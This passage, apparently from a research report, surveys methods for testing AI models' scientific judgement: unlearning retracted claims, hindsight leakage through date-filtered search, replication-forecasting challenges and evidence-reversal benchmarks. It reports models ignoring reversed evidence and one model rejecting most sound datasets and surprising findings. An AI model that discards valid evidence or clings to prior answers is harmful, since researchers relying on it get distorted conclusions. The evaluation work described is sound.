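Unlearning avoids the problem of weak models by starting with a capable one and training it further to stop giving certain information. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried this on individual scientific claims, including 141 from 91 retracted papers. They prepared several kinds of question about each claim, such as multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank, and divided them into two sets. They trained a model to stop answering one set correctly and tested it on both. If the training had removed the claims themselves, the model should fail the other set too.

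The table shows the share of exactly correct answers about retracted claims when the first set was used for unlearning. "Gradient difference" makes the correct answers less likely while training the model to keep other knowledge. "Preference method" is a variant that treats the correct answers as ones to avoid.

| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | General knowledge test |
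|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before | 88% | 85% | 59% |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 45% | 78% | 59% |
| Llama, before | 85% | 76% | 65% |
| Llama, gradient difference | 68% | 75% | 65% |
| Llama, preference method | 33% | 13% | 51% |

Gradient difference mostly limited forgetting to the questions used for unlearning. The forgetting spread further when the researchers swapped the two sets. Among the questions OLMo had not trained on, the share it answered exactly fell from 88% to 55%, though a more lenient measure fell only from 95 to 83 out of 100. The preference method made Llama fail both sets, but Llama also lost 14 percentage points on the general knowledge test. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress particular wordings. They did not try methods that work directly on a model's internal representations, which might do better.

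A backtest also requires the model to remember the original claim but forget that it was later discredited, whereas Paul and colleagues want models to stop repeating retracted claims. Deleting the sentence "5-HTTLPR does not make people more prone to depression under stress" would leave plenty of other evidence against the claim. Reviews describe candidate-gene research as a failure, textbooks leave the gene out, and genetics papers now routinely use huge samples and very strict thresholds. A model could infer from any of these that a study of 847 people was unlikely to hold up.

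A tester could try to delete those traces too, but removing a model's knowledge of why genetics needs large samples will make it worse at reading genetics papers. Deleting all such knowledge would also remove ideas that a careful reader could have used at the time, since Helen Colhoun and colleagues warned about small samples and publication bias in March 2003.

### Searching the past with a current search engine

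A model with no memory of later events can still learn about them from its search tool. Google and other search engines can limit results to a date range, but Paleka and colleagues explain that this is unreliable because the engine may lack a page's original publication date, the owner may have edited the page since, and an old article may appear beside newer comments or headlines. For example, a search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo that was limited to January through September 2024 returned a page supposedly from January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

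In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They searched for information on about 390 forecasting questions, accepting only pages that supposedly predated each question. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. They then gave a model pages for 93 questions whose answers Google had revealed. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.24 with only the clean pages, the same as with no pages, and 0.11 with the pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it.

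Leaks were more common with earlier cutoff dates. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025, probably because older pages had more time to change. Web pages from 2003 have had more than twenty years to change, although the text of journal articles changes much less.

A later summary can reveal an outcome by what it omits. One question was whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024. The date filter let through a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. Similarly, a recent review of the causes of depression that never mentions 5-HTTLPR would show a model that the claim had not held up.

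A search limited to old pages can reveal later knowledge even if the pages have never changed, because a current search engine ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for work on serotonin and depression up to 2003 would probably put the 5-HTTLPR paper near the top, although it was then one new study among many.

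Filtering out every page with later information creates a different bias. Suppose ten health websites praised the gene finding in 2003, and eight later added a paragraph about failed replications. A filter will remove those eight and leave any page that was sceptical of the finding from the start, so the remaining pages are more sceptical than the web was in 2003. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can look better than it is when a filter removes old articles that would have misled it.

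### Frozen collections

Researchers can avoid edited pages by saving copies in advance. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) gave each of several hundred forecasting questions its own offline collection of tens of thousands of web pages. The second edition, described in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), has 1,417 questions from October 2025, with about 10,100 saved pages for each. FutureSearch, the company behind the series, has since released a third edition with 2,386 questions. *FutureSim* (2026) similarly blocks web access and uses a collection of 7.36 million news articles, which become available to the AI day by day.

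Saved pages can't change, but the model that reads them may have been trained on later information. Liptay and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, with a training cutoff in January 2026, seemed to use such information on their October 2025 questions. Later events can also affect which saved pages come first in their search tool, because it ranks results with a live Google search before dropping pages outside the collection.

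Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, keep later knowledge out of search rankings by scoring pages on their words, using statistics only from documents that predate the forecast. For background, they use the last version of each Wikipedia article before the forecast date. They also offer a web search screened by an AI reviewer, which withholds any page that contains later information or has an unclear date. The reviewer sees neither the question nor the answer, and it withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages.

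*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) makes the usual objection to frozen collections, that they restrict what an AI can look up. Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters with eight models and 287 questions. Searching only the saved archive gave the models about four-fifths of the improvement they got from searching the archive and the screened web together. The gap was larger on questions about health, technology and culture, where the decisive pages often came from companies or regulators instead of newspapers. A collection made up mostly of news would therefore be a poor choice for scientific claims.

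Bench to the Future saved its web pages while the outcomes were still unknown. Nobody did this for gene claims in 2003, so a tester has to rebuild the collection from journals and archives, already knowing which claims held up.

### What a title-only check can miss

A quick way to check whether a model already knows a paper is to give it the title and ask what the paper contains. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this in *IdeaScientist* with five models and ten papers published after the date of their test. None of the models recognised any of the papers. The team gave only the titles because an abstract would have revealed the content, and they say the result can't rule out contamination.

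Ten papers is also a very small sample. A model that recognised a quarter of all such papers would still have about a 6% chance of recognising none of the ten.

The main problem, which larger samples would not solve, is that a model can have learned something without being able to recall it on request. Talkie recalled only 2.9% of the events before its cutoff until it learned to answer questions, and 34.5% afterwards, though it had presumably read about most of them all along. Recall can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In a test by Paleka and colleagues, GPT-4o identified no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023 when the instructions said that its knowledge ended in October. It gave the correct date, 15 November, when they said November instead. This may have been a good guess, since the press had discussed a possible visit in October.

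A model's training data can cover a reversal without including the original paper. The model might fail to recognise the title *Influence of Life Stress on Depression* even though it was trained on fifty articles about the failure of candidate genes. If it can describe the paper and its later reversal, it has failed the check, and the tester should drop the claim or treat the answer as contaminated.

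### An evidence file for 2003

Suppose a tester wants to give a model everything relevant to the 5-HTTLPR claim as of December 2003. The file would include the original paper, the experiments in mice and monkeys, the brain scans and the earlier conflicting gene studies. It would also include general work on genetic associations, such as Joel Hirschhorn's 2002 review, which found that few of them replicated. Later knowledge could enter at every step:

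| Step | How later knowledge enters | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the claim | The tester remembers it because it failed | Draw claims at random from gene papers published in 2003 |
| Wording it | Later disputes suggest which qualifications to add | Start from the 2003 paper's own summary |
| Searching | Terms such as "false positive" come from later criticism, and later fame affects the ranking | Take terms from the paper and rank only by matching words |
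| Checking dates | A catalogue lists a 2004 article under 2003, or a whole journal under its first year | Find out when each article became public |
| Copying the text | Journal websites show corrections, retractions and later papers that cite the article | Use scans or copies saved at the time |
| Choosing documents | The tester includes the warnings that proved right | Fix a rule in advance and apply it to control claims too |
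| Shortening | An AI summary dwells on the weaknesses that critics later made famous | Supply whole papers or their original abstracts |
| Asking the question | "Did this finding survive?" suggests that it may not have | Use the same neutral question for every claim |
| Answering | The model learned the outcome in training | Use a model with an early cutoff, or measure the leak |

The tester's choice of documents can make the same model look credulous or wise, and this is easy to overlook when every document is genuine and correctly dated. Suppose a model knows nothing after 2003 and reasons perfectly from the file it receives. If the file contains the animal experiments and brain scans but no general warnings, the model might reasonably think that 1 in 5 such hypotheses is true. With a significance threshold of 0.05 and power of 0.5, the paper's positive result then makes the claim about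 71% likely. If the file contains the warnings but not the biology, the model might reasonably start from 1 in 100, and the same result makes the claim only about 9% likely. Because the claim failed, the squared error is 0.51 with the first file and less than 0.01 with the second.

A fixed rule helps, but someone who knows the outcome can also bias the rule. "Every paper on the serotonin transporter and depression before 2004" could miss Hirschhorn's review, which covers genetic associations in general, even though the rule sounds neutral. Adding "and all reviews of why such studies fail" would include the review but bias the file towards doubt. It would be safer to include all reviews of genetic association studies from a fixed period, whatever they concluded, and to use the same rule for a control such as APOE and cognitive ageing.

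The tester can also ask a researcher who doesn't know the history to build a second file, then give both files to the same model. If the model gives the claim a 15% probability with the tester's file and 40% with the other, the choice of documents is affecting the result, and the tester should compare the documents in the two files before drawing conclusions about the model.

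## Predicting replication results before they are published

A tester doesn't have to hide an outcome that nobody has published yet. Suppose a psychology paper from 2012 reports an effect, and a team has just repeated the experiment but not released its result. A model can read the paper and everything written about it since without finding out whether the effect replicated. Once the team publishes, the tester can score the model's forecast.

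Predicting replication results before they are published removes the most direct form of hindsight leakage, but a current model can still use evidence that appeared after the original study. Its training data includes years of failed replications in psychology. If it predicts that a 2012 experiment on ego depletion won't replicate, it may be relying on the large tests that failed later. That is sensible when forecasting another replication, but it doesn't show that the model would have been cautious in 2012. Each test is also useful only for a short time, because the results can enter the training data of new models once they are published.

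### How SCORE chose its claims

SCORE, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded, produced a large supply of such outcomes and published them in April 2026. Tyner and colleagues describe in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* how they chose the claims:

1. They drew 3,900 papers at random from 62 journals in the social and behavioural sciences, balanced by journal and by year from 2009 to 2018.
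2. They made 1,500 of these papers eligible for replication.
3. They looked for research teams with the right expertise and resources. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164.

The third step was not random, and it raised psychology's share of the papers from 24% to 35%. But nobody knew the outcomes when the teams chose their papers, so the sample contains failures and control claims in roughly their natural proportions. Each team wrote a plan, put it through peer review, and registered it before starting.

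Of the 164 papers, 49% replicated by the most common criterion, a statistically significant effect with the original pattern. Papers with several claims received partial credit, so a paper counted as three quarters of a success if three of its four claims replicated. When each claim is counted separately, 151 of 274 replicated, or 55%. In 24 cases the replication found a significant effect with the opposite pattern.

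### What counts as success

The thirteen ways of judging success, which produced success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, can give conflicting results for an ordinary study. The median original paper found a correlation of 0.25 in about 206 people, and the median replication found 0.10 in about 545. If one study had exactly these results, the replication's 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.18.

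- The interval excludes zero, so the replication succeeds by the common criterion.
- It also excludes 0.25, so the replication fails by the strictest criterion, which asks whether the replication's interval contains the original effect.
- Pooling the two studies gives a clearly significant effect, so the replication succeeds by the most generous criterion. But the pooled result includes the original finding, which was significant to begin with.

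A model that gave this claim a 90% chance of replicating would have a squared error of 0.01 under the first criterion and 0.81 under the second, so the tester has to tell the model which criterion applies. One failed replication doesn't prove a claim false, so the probability that a claim will replicate can differ from the probability that it is true.

### What people could predict

SCORE also asked people to forecast replications through two projects. In Replication Markets, participants filled in surveys and traded contracts that paid out according to the replication result, and the organisers read the market price as a probability. repliCATS used small groups. Its *Resources* page lists four steps: each person investigates the paper alone, the group discusses it, everyone makes an estimate, and the organisers combine the estimates. Participants also comment on their reasoning.

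The two projects covered about 3,000 papers, but Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, could check the forecasts against only 37 replications. Replication Markets was right 76% of the time and repliCATS 78%, each on its best measure. (The Center for Open Science's announcement gives the two figures in the opposite order.) The difference is one correct answer, 28 versus 29, and each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. The median results, 73% and 68%, are fairer estimates because they were not selected for being the highest.

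Both methods ranked claims equally well. Given one claim that replicated and one that did not, each typically rated the replicated claim higher 76% of the time (an AUC of 0.76), compared with 50% for guessing.

In older prediction markets, experts tended to overestimate how many studies would replicate. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) pools four of these markets, which covered 103 studies and were right about 73% of them. Predictions of failure were right in 28 of 31 cases, but predictions of success were right in only 47 of 72. In total, 50 studies replicated, compared with the 72 that traders expected.

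### What the automated systems could predict

Three teams built automated forecasters for SCORE. Pennsylvania State University built Synthetic Markets, a prediction market whose traders were programs. The University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, and TwoSix Technologies built A+. The Center for Open Science reports that none was consistently effective.

*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes these systems, which were trained to predict expert ratings. That may partly explain this result. Suppose expert ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes, and a system's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the ratings. If the scores contain no information about the outcomes beyond what comes from the ratings, their correlation with the outcomes will be 0.2. A few dozen replications would often be too few to detect a correlation that weak.

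An earlier synthetic market had seemed much more accurate. Penn State reported an accuracy of about 90%, but the system had scored only 68 of 192 papers. If it had guessed on the rest, its accuracy would have been about 64%. It is reasonable for a system to decline to answer when it has no basis for a forecast, but testers should report how often this happens alongside the accuracy.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later version in which people and programs traded together. The researchers ran these markets in April 2023 on 30 SCORE claims whose outcomes were still unpublished. They described each paper with 41 features, such as its statistical results and details of its authors and journal. Each program represented one of 402 earlier replications. If a new paper's features were similar enough to those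 of the earlier study, the program bought "will replicate" or "will not replicate" contracts, depending on how that study had turned out.

When only programs traded, the final prices ranged from 0.61 to 0.76, so the market predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, but 17 did. Its 57% accuracy is the same as answering "yes" every time. Its Brier score, calculated from the published prices, is 0.249, almost the same as for a constant prediction of 0.5.

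Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets matched or beat the programs alone in every field except marketing and education. Over all 30 claims, the advantage nearly disappears: the mixed markets got 16 right and had a Brier score of 0.246. People trading without programs covered 15 of the claims. Their average error was much smaller than the programs' in psychology (0.38 compared with 0.53) but larger in sociology (0.54 compared with 0.47). Each field had only five claims, so one surprising result can reverse such a comparison.

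### Three rounds of a public challenge

The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to anyone with its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received hundreds of past replication results for training and a set of new claims to score from 0 to 1, using language models or any other automated method. For each claim, they got details of the article, the result chosen for replication and, where available, its effect size and p-value. They could also get the full papers. One claim, with a p-value of 0.006, was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time.

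| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for forecasts | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

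In Round 1, all the teams beat random numbers, which would score about 0.33 on average. But a team that had entered 0.5 for all 132 claims would have come first. About half the claims replicated at every level of confidence, so the teams' confidence levels contained almost no information about which claims would replicate.

The Center for Open Science gave the teams the Round 1 outcomes as extra training data for Round 2, in which seven new teams joined eight returning ones. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 between rounds, and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. Scores for claims that failed to replicate were still too high, centring on about 0.5, compared with about 0.6 for claims that replicated.

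People have achieved a similar separation. In a study of online experiments, researchers used market prices to choose which findings to replicate. The Center for Open Science reports that 83% of the 12 highest-priced findings replicated, compared with 33% of the lowest-priced, a gap of 50 points compared with 45 for the teams in Round 2. The median team in Round 2 had an AUC of 0.66, well below the 0.76 of SCORE's human forecasters. These comparisons use different claims, so neither shows whether people or machines forecast better. According to the preprint on the first two rounds, the top models did as well as or better than earlier efforts, depending on which claims are compared.

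Round 3 used claims from a different source, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior. Teams scored 46 claims, 41 of which had a completed replication. Just over half of the teams beat 0.25, and several had scores far above it.

### Why calibration got worse in Round 3

A Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty equals f(1 − f), where f is the share of claims that replicated. It was almost the same in all three rounds, at 0.249, 0.247 and 0.249. Resolution measures how much the replication rates of highly rated and poorly rated claims differ from the overall rate. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed rates.

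The rates in the table give a rough estimate of resolution. In Round 2, the top fifth of claims replicated 23 points more often than average and the bottom fifth 22 points less often. If the middle claims matched the average, resolution was 0.2 × 0.23² + 0.2 × 0.22², or about 0.020, which would give a Brier score of about 0.227 with perfect calibration. The same calculation for Round 3 gives a resolution of about 0.010 and a best possible score of about 0.239, which leaves little room for error. The Center for Open Science thinks automated forecasts need to score below 0.20 consistently to be useful for research evaluation, and even Round 2's resolution is far too low for that.

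The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had learned to expect the replication rates of the earlier rounds. Assuming a rate of 55% when the true rate is 46% makes forecasts 9 points too high on average. This adds about 0.09², or 0.008, to the score, which would raise the best possible score from 0.239 to 0.247 and remove most of the advantage over always forecasting 0.5. The teams were also overconfident, since the claims they rated highest replicated much less often than they had predicted. Together these errors could easily push a team with some real ability above 0.25.

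This may not have been poor judgement about the claims. With only 41 claims, the 46% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the health studies may be no less replicable than SCORE's. But a research assistant will often work in unfamiliar fields. If it applies one field's base rate to another without adjusting for the difference, it will systematically overestimate or underestimate how often claims replicate.

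### How much of the progress is real

Teams could submit up to three sets of forecasts per round, and the Center for Open Science counted only the best. This helps lucky teams, especially in a short test. Suppose a team knows nothing and randomly gives each claim a probability of 0.4 or 0.6. To beat a score of 0.25, its forecasts must be on the correct side of 0.5 for more than 55% of the claims.

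| Claims | Chance with one attempt | Chance with the best of three unrelated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 13% | 33% |
| 41 | 27% | 60% |

If all 15 teams in Round 3 had guessed like this, we would expect about nine to beat the baseline. Eight did, so that count alone is no evidence of skill. The 32-point gap between the top-rated and bottom-rated claims is better evidence, but it also comes from each team's best attempt. By a rough calculation, choosing the best of three unrelated guesses would produce a gap of about 18 points in Round 3. A team's three attempts are probably similar, which would make the gap produced by choosing the best one smaller.

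Luck can't explain the Round 2 results. If the teams had guessed, about five of the 15 would have got below 0.25, but all 15 did. According to the preprint, nearly all the models did too, so choosing the best attempt made little difference to that result. That choice might create a gap of about 10 points, far smaller than the 45-point gap in the results.

A more serious concern is that the Round 1 outcomes may have revealed some of the Round 2 answers. The two rounds used 262 claims from SCORE, which ran replications of 274 claims from only 164 papers. Most papers contributed a single claim, so the others must have averaged more than two each. If the organisers divided the claims at random, a paper with three claims had a 75% chance of appearing in both rounds.

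Claims from the same paper often share participants, measures and methods, so whether one replicates can help predict whether another will. This is especially likely where a replication team used an existing dataset, because it could test several claims on the same people. A program with no ability to judge evidence could then raise its score for a Round 2 claim just because another claim from the same paper had replicated in Round 1.

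The Center for Open Science has not said in its announcements how it divided the claims, so the overlap is possible but unconfirmed. Anyone with the claim lists could check by rescoring Round 2 using only papers absent from Round 1. If the gap stays near 45 points, shared papers don't explain the improvement.

Even without shared papers, the Round 1 outcomes would have helped teams learn what tends to replicate in SCORE, because they came from the same journals, years and replication programme. That learning is legitimate, but it may not carry over to other research. Only Round 3 tested whether it does, and performance fell. The Center for Open Science promised a more thorough analysis for autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published it by early December.

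### Simulated participants

Another approach is to have a language model take part in the experiment. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) used 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018. Nine of the findings had replicated with people and five had not.

In one of the experiments, participants imagine buying an item and decide whether to travel 20 minutes to another shop to save $20. People are more willing to go when the item costs $30 than when it costs $250. Saynova and colleagues had four models answer such questions 1,000 times for each version of an experiment, then ran the original statistical test on the answers. The researchers counted a significant effect in the original direction as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

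They report F1 scores of up to 77% for Mistral 7B, 67% for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, and 55% for Qwen 2 7B. The F1 score here combines the share of "will replicate" predictions that were right with the share of replicable findings that the model identified. Predicting "will replicate" every time would score 78% on the 14 experiments, slightly better than the best model.

Mistral gave usable answers for 11 experiments and predicted eight of them correctly. Predicting that every experiment would replicate would have got seven right. Mistral's 77% is also its best score across several settings for how randomly it chose its words. At other settings that kept at least 11 experiments, it scored 36% and 67%.

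Saynova and colleagues emphasise that the models rarely "replicated" a finding that had failed in people, but some models rarely found any effect. At its least random setting, Llama apparently predicted success only once, correctly, and missed the other seven of the eight replicable findings. A model that doubted almost every finding would produce the same pattern. They also counted a replication as failed when a model's answers were so similar that there was no variation to test.

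Too little variation in the answers could also make effects look enormous, because researchers usually divide the difference between two groups by the spread. In 12 cases the simulated effect was larger than 4 standard deviations, and one reached 21.6, while no effect in Many Labs 2 was larger than 2.

The models were not forecasting, because the results were already public. All four came out years after 2018, and their training data probably included descriptions of the shopping experiment, which dates from 1981. A model could repeat the textbook result, and the simulation would then measure its recall of the finding. In a harder test based on the same project, Forsell and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study*, had researchers trade on the outcomes of 24 of its studies, and the markets predicted 75% of them correctly.

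Simulated participants may also confirm published results too often. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects published in dozens of psychology experiments. If only half of those effects would replicate in people, as in SCORE, then at least 23% of the published effects would appear in the simulation but not in people.

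### What a replication forecast leaves out

Most of these tests concern social science. Of the 402 outcomes that Chakravorti and colleagues used to train their programs, 351 came from psychology and economics. Features that help predict replication in those fields, such as a p-value close to 0.05, would not have helped anyone notice the phosphate in the arsenic bacteria's growth medium. SCORE also left out qualitative research and claims that an effect is absent, so it can't test whether a model accepts claims of "no effect" too easily.

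The score also doesn't depend on a system's reasons, so a system that notices a flaw in an experiment can score the same as one that has only learned that small studies in that journal often fail. Teams in the challenge had to describe their general method but not justify each forecast. The organizers of a future round could ask for a short justification for each one, as repliCATS did with its participants.

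A claim can also replicate and still be wrong. As Tyner and colleagues point out, an original study and its replication may share a faulty measure or hidden cause. Before 1998, observational studies repeatedly found less heart disease among women who took hormones. A model that predicted the same result from the next observational study would probably have scored well, even if it wrongly attributed the lower rate of heart disease to the hormones.

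## Testing whether AI finds errors and follows the evidence

A model can correctly forecast a replication's result without detecting anything wrong with the original study. To check whether it detects problems, a tester can give it a flawed paper and ask for the flaw, or change the evidence and see whether its answer changes.

### Finding errors in published papers

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 known errors. They started from withdrawal notices on the preprint site arXiv and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had admitted it, a reader could find it from the paper alone, and the paper was from 2024 or later. Of the 91 errors, 59 led to a correction and 32 to a retraction.

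Each model received a paper's text and images and had to list every error with its location. Son and colleagues measured recall, the share of known errors that the model found, and precision, the share of its reported errors that were known errors. The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. A user would have to check about 16 of its reported errors to find one known error.

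The true precision might be a little higher, because a real error missing from the list counts as a false alarm. But when experts reviewed the reports by o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on two papers, they found only one unlisted error that was probably real, a wrong unit. On a mathematics paper, both models criticised only the section that the actual mistake did not affect.

SPOT mostly tests careful checking, which is only part of scientific caution. Of its errors, 37 are in equations or proofs and 27 are duplicated images, but only four involve statistics and two involve experimental design. The main weaknesses of the hormone studies and the 5-HTTLPR paper were in statistics and experimental design. SPOT also leaves out disputed cases, so the arsenic paper would not qualify, because most of its authors still defend it.

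### Higher scores and public notices

Newer models do much better on part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 26 of SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, which contain 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%) in a single attempt. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). PAT divides a paper into parts, uses more computation on the harder ones and combines the results into one review.

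Jayaram and colleagues list these results beside o3's 21.1%, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The 21.1% covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated images, all of which o3 missed. o3 found 62.6% of the proof errors when it had four attempts. The newer study also used a more generous grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The study doesn't report precision for SPOT, so readers can't tell how many false alarms came with the 26 correct reports.

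Public notices of the errors could also have helped PAT. Son and colleagues chose papers from 2024 onwards so that GPT-4o, which they used to filter the papers, would not have seen them in training. This protects less with each new model, since newer models may have trained on the papers and on public descriptions of their errors. A withdrawal notice often names the faulty theorem, a PubPeer comment describes the problem in detail, and SPOT's own answers have been public since 2025. PAT also uses Google search to check its findings, and a search for the paper's title could find the notice. Jayaram and colleagues don't mention blocking such pages or checking whether the model had already seen them in training.

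PAT clearly did more than recall in some cases. For a paper on Banach spaces, it constructed a counterexample to a false claim that the single attempt had accepted. Better evidence comes from papers that had no notices to find. Google offered PAT to authors before they submitted to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. Of the authors who answered a survey, 11.6% of 124 at STOC and 35.4% of 733 at ICML said that it had found a significant theoretical error, one that took over an hour to fix. Satisfied users may have been more likely to reply, but memory can't explain these results. More than a third of respondents in each group did not rate the feedback as mostly or entirely factual, so false alarms remain a problem.

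Planting new errors in papers also avoids the notices. *FLAWS* (2025) does this with errors written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was the best of five models at finding faulty assumptions, narrowly ahead of DeepSeek's reasoning model. Gemini came last despite having written most of those errors, so writing them gave it no obvious advantage.

### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Even a model that finds errors may not let them affect its conclusions. The researchers behind *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* tested this with 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell datasets, which record gene activity in individual cells. They made three altered versions of the data for each question:

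- In the neutral version, they shuffled and renamed entries without affecting the answer.
- In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence for the correct answer.
- In the reversed version, they changed the data to support a different option.

Every edit was confirmed with a statistic chosen in advance. Three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) answered each question three times per version, for a total of 162 runs for each kind of edit.

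One question was which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels in a human hamstring tendon. The right answer was PECAM1. After the researchers deleted PECAM1 from the data, Opus 5.5 noticed it was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". When they swapped the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, the data pointed to PAX7, but Opus still answered PECAM1.

After withdrawal, the models said in only 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. After reversal, they followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra followed the new evidence in 65% and 63% of runs. The neutral edits changed almost nothing, so the other changes were not just random variation. The margins of error are wide, though, because there were only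 18 questions. Opus, for example, followed the new evidence after reversal in 59% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 80%.

The withdrawal result partly reflects the format, because the models had to pick one of the options. When the researchers added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the models chose it in 57% of the withdrawal runs and never on the intact data. Even without that option, the models' average stated confidence fell from 90 to 69 out of 100 after withdrawal, a sign of caution that a test recording only the final answer would miss.

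The reversal result is harder to excuse, although a scientist might also distrust data that contradict well-established biology. In one run, Sonnet found that a gene known from the eye's rod cells was far more active in cone cells, and concluded that the data were mislabelled. That conclusion could be sensible, but most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. The models also answered 83% of the questions correctly without any data, so they had little need to examine the data they were given.

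Hiding the gene names on ten of the questions showed how much prior knowledge had kept the AI from following the evidence. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with the data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%.

Agents also ignore results they gathered themselves. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examines agents working through chemistry problems, such as identifying the substances in an unknown solution. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of 619 tasks and changed their output in response to contradictory evidence in only 26%. Another AI model labelled the steps, and the agents did not use reasoning models, so these figures may overstate the problem for the systems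 of late 2026.

### Sound data and surprising results

An agent can also reject evidence that it should accept. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 203 tasks based on real data from the life sciences. Some datasets contained planted defects and others were sound, and the instructions didn't reveal which were which. In the data-checking tasks, each of the eight models saw eight sound datasets. The models correctly accepted the data in only 19 of these 64 cases (29.7%).

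GPT-6 Astra handled the defective data best, scoring 91 out of 100, but accepted only one of its eight sound datasets. Claude Opus 5 scored 84 on the defective data and accepted five of its eight sound datasets. If Huang and colleagues had tested only flawed data, Astra would have looked like the most careful model. Eight sound datasets per model are too few for a precise comparison, but they are enough to show that Astra often failed to accept sound data.

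The models did not always act on the problems they found. They got full marks for recognising a planted difficulty in 425 analyses, but in 126 of these (29.6%) they got only half marks for reflecting it in their conclusions. An assistant would show the same fault if it mentioned a confounding factor but ignored it in its summary.

Huang and colleagues also tested how models respond to surprising results. They first asked a model to predict a relationship, for example whether higher activity of a certain gene goes with more or less of a trait. They then gave it evidence for the opposite and asked it to propose a hypothesis. Some of the surprising results were already in the real data. For others, the researchers reversed a known relationship and recalculated the supporting statistics to match.

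Kimi K3 accepted the surprising evidence and proposed a hypothesis in 92.3% of these cases, while Astra declined to every time. Astra often gave a good reason, such as a weakness in the evidence. But a surprising result can be either an error or a discovery, and responding the same way almost every time doesn't show that a model can distinguish the two. Astra's reluctance also depended on the subject, since it followed conflicting evidence in separate tasks on nuclear decay.

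### Altering a historical case

The same method would work on a documented reversal. A tester could write several versions of an old study, change one feature in each, and check whether the model's confidence moves in the right direction and by a reasonable amount.

A tester could disguise a case based on the 5-HTTLPR study by replacing the gene with an invented one, NORVEL2, and replacing depression under stress with migraine among night workers. The tester has to change more than the gene's name because, in the experiment with hidden gene names, the models still recognised one study from its background description and answered its question correctly 80% of the time without data.

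The basic version might read:

> A study of 800 people finds that night work raises the risk of migraine more in people with the short version of NORVEL2 than in others. The difference is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. If the claim is true, a study of this size has a 50% chance of detecting the effect. About 1 in 20 earlier claims of this kind have held up.

Before the study, the odds that the claim is true are 1 to 19. A significant result is ten times as likely if the claim is true (50%) as if it is false (5%), so it multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 19. This gives a probability of 34%. For the other versions, the tester keeps the same assumed effect and recalculates the study's power:

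| Version | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 10 | 34% |
| Paragraphs reordered, gene renamed again | 10 | 34% |
| 3,200 people | 19.5 | 51% |
| 200 people | 3.3 | 15% |
| 800 people, result not significant | 0.53 | 3% |
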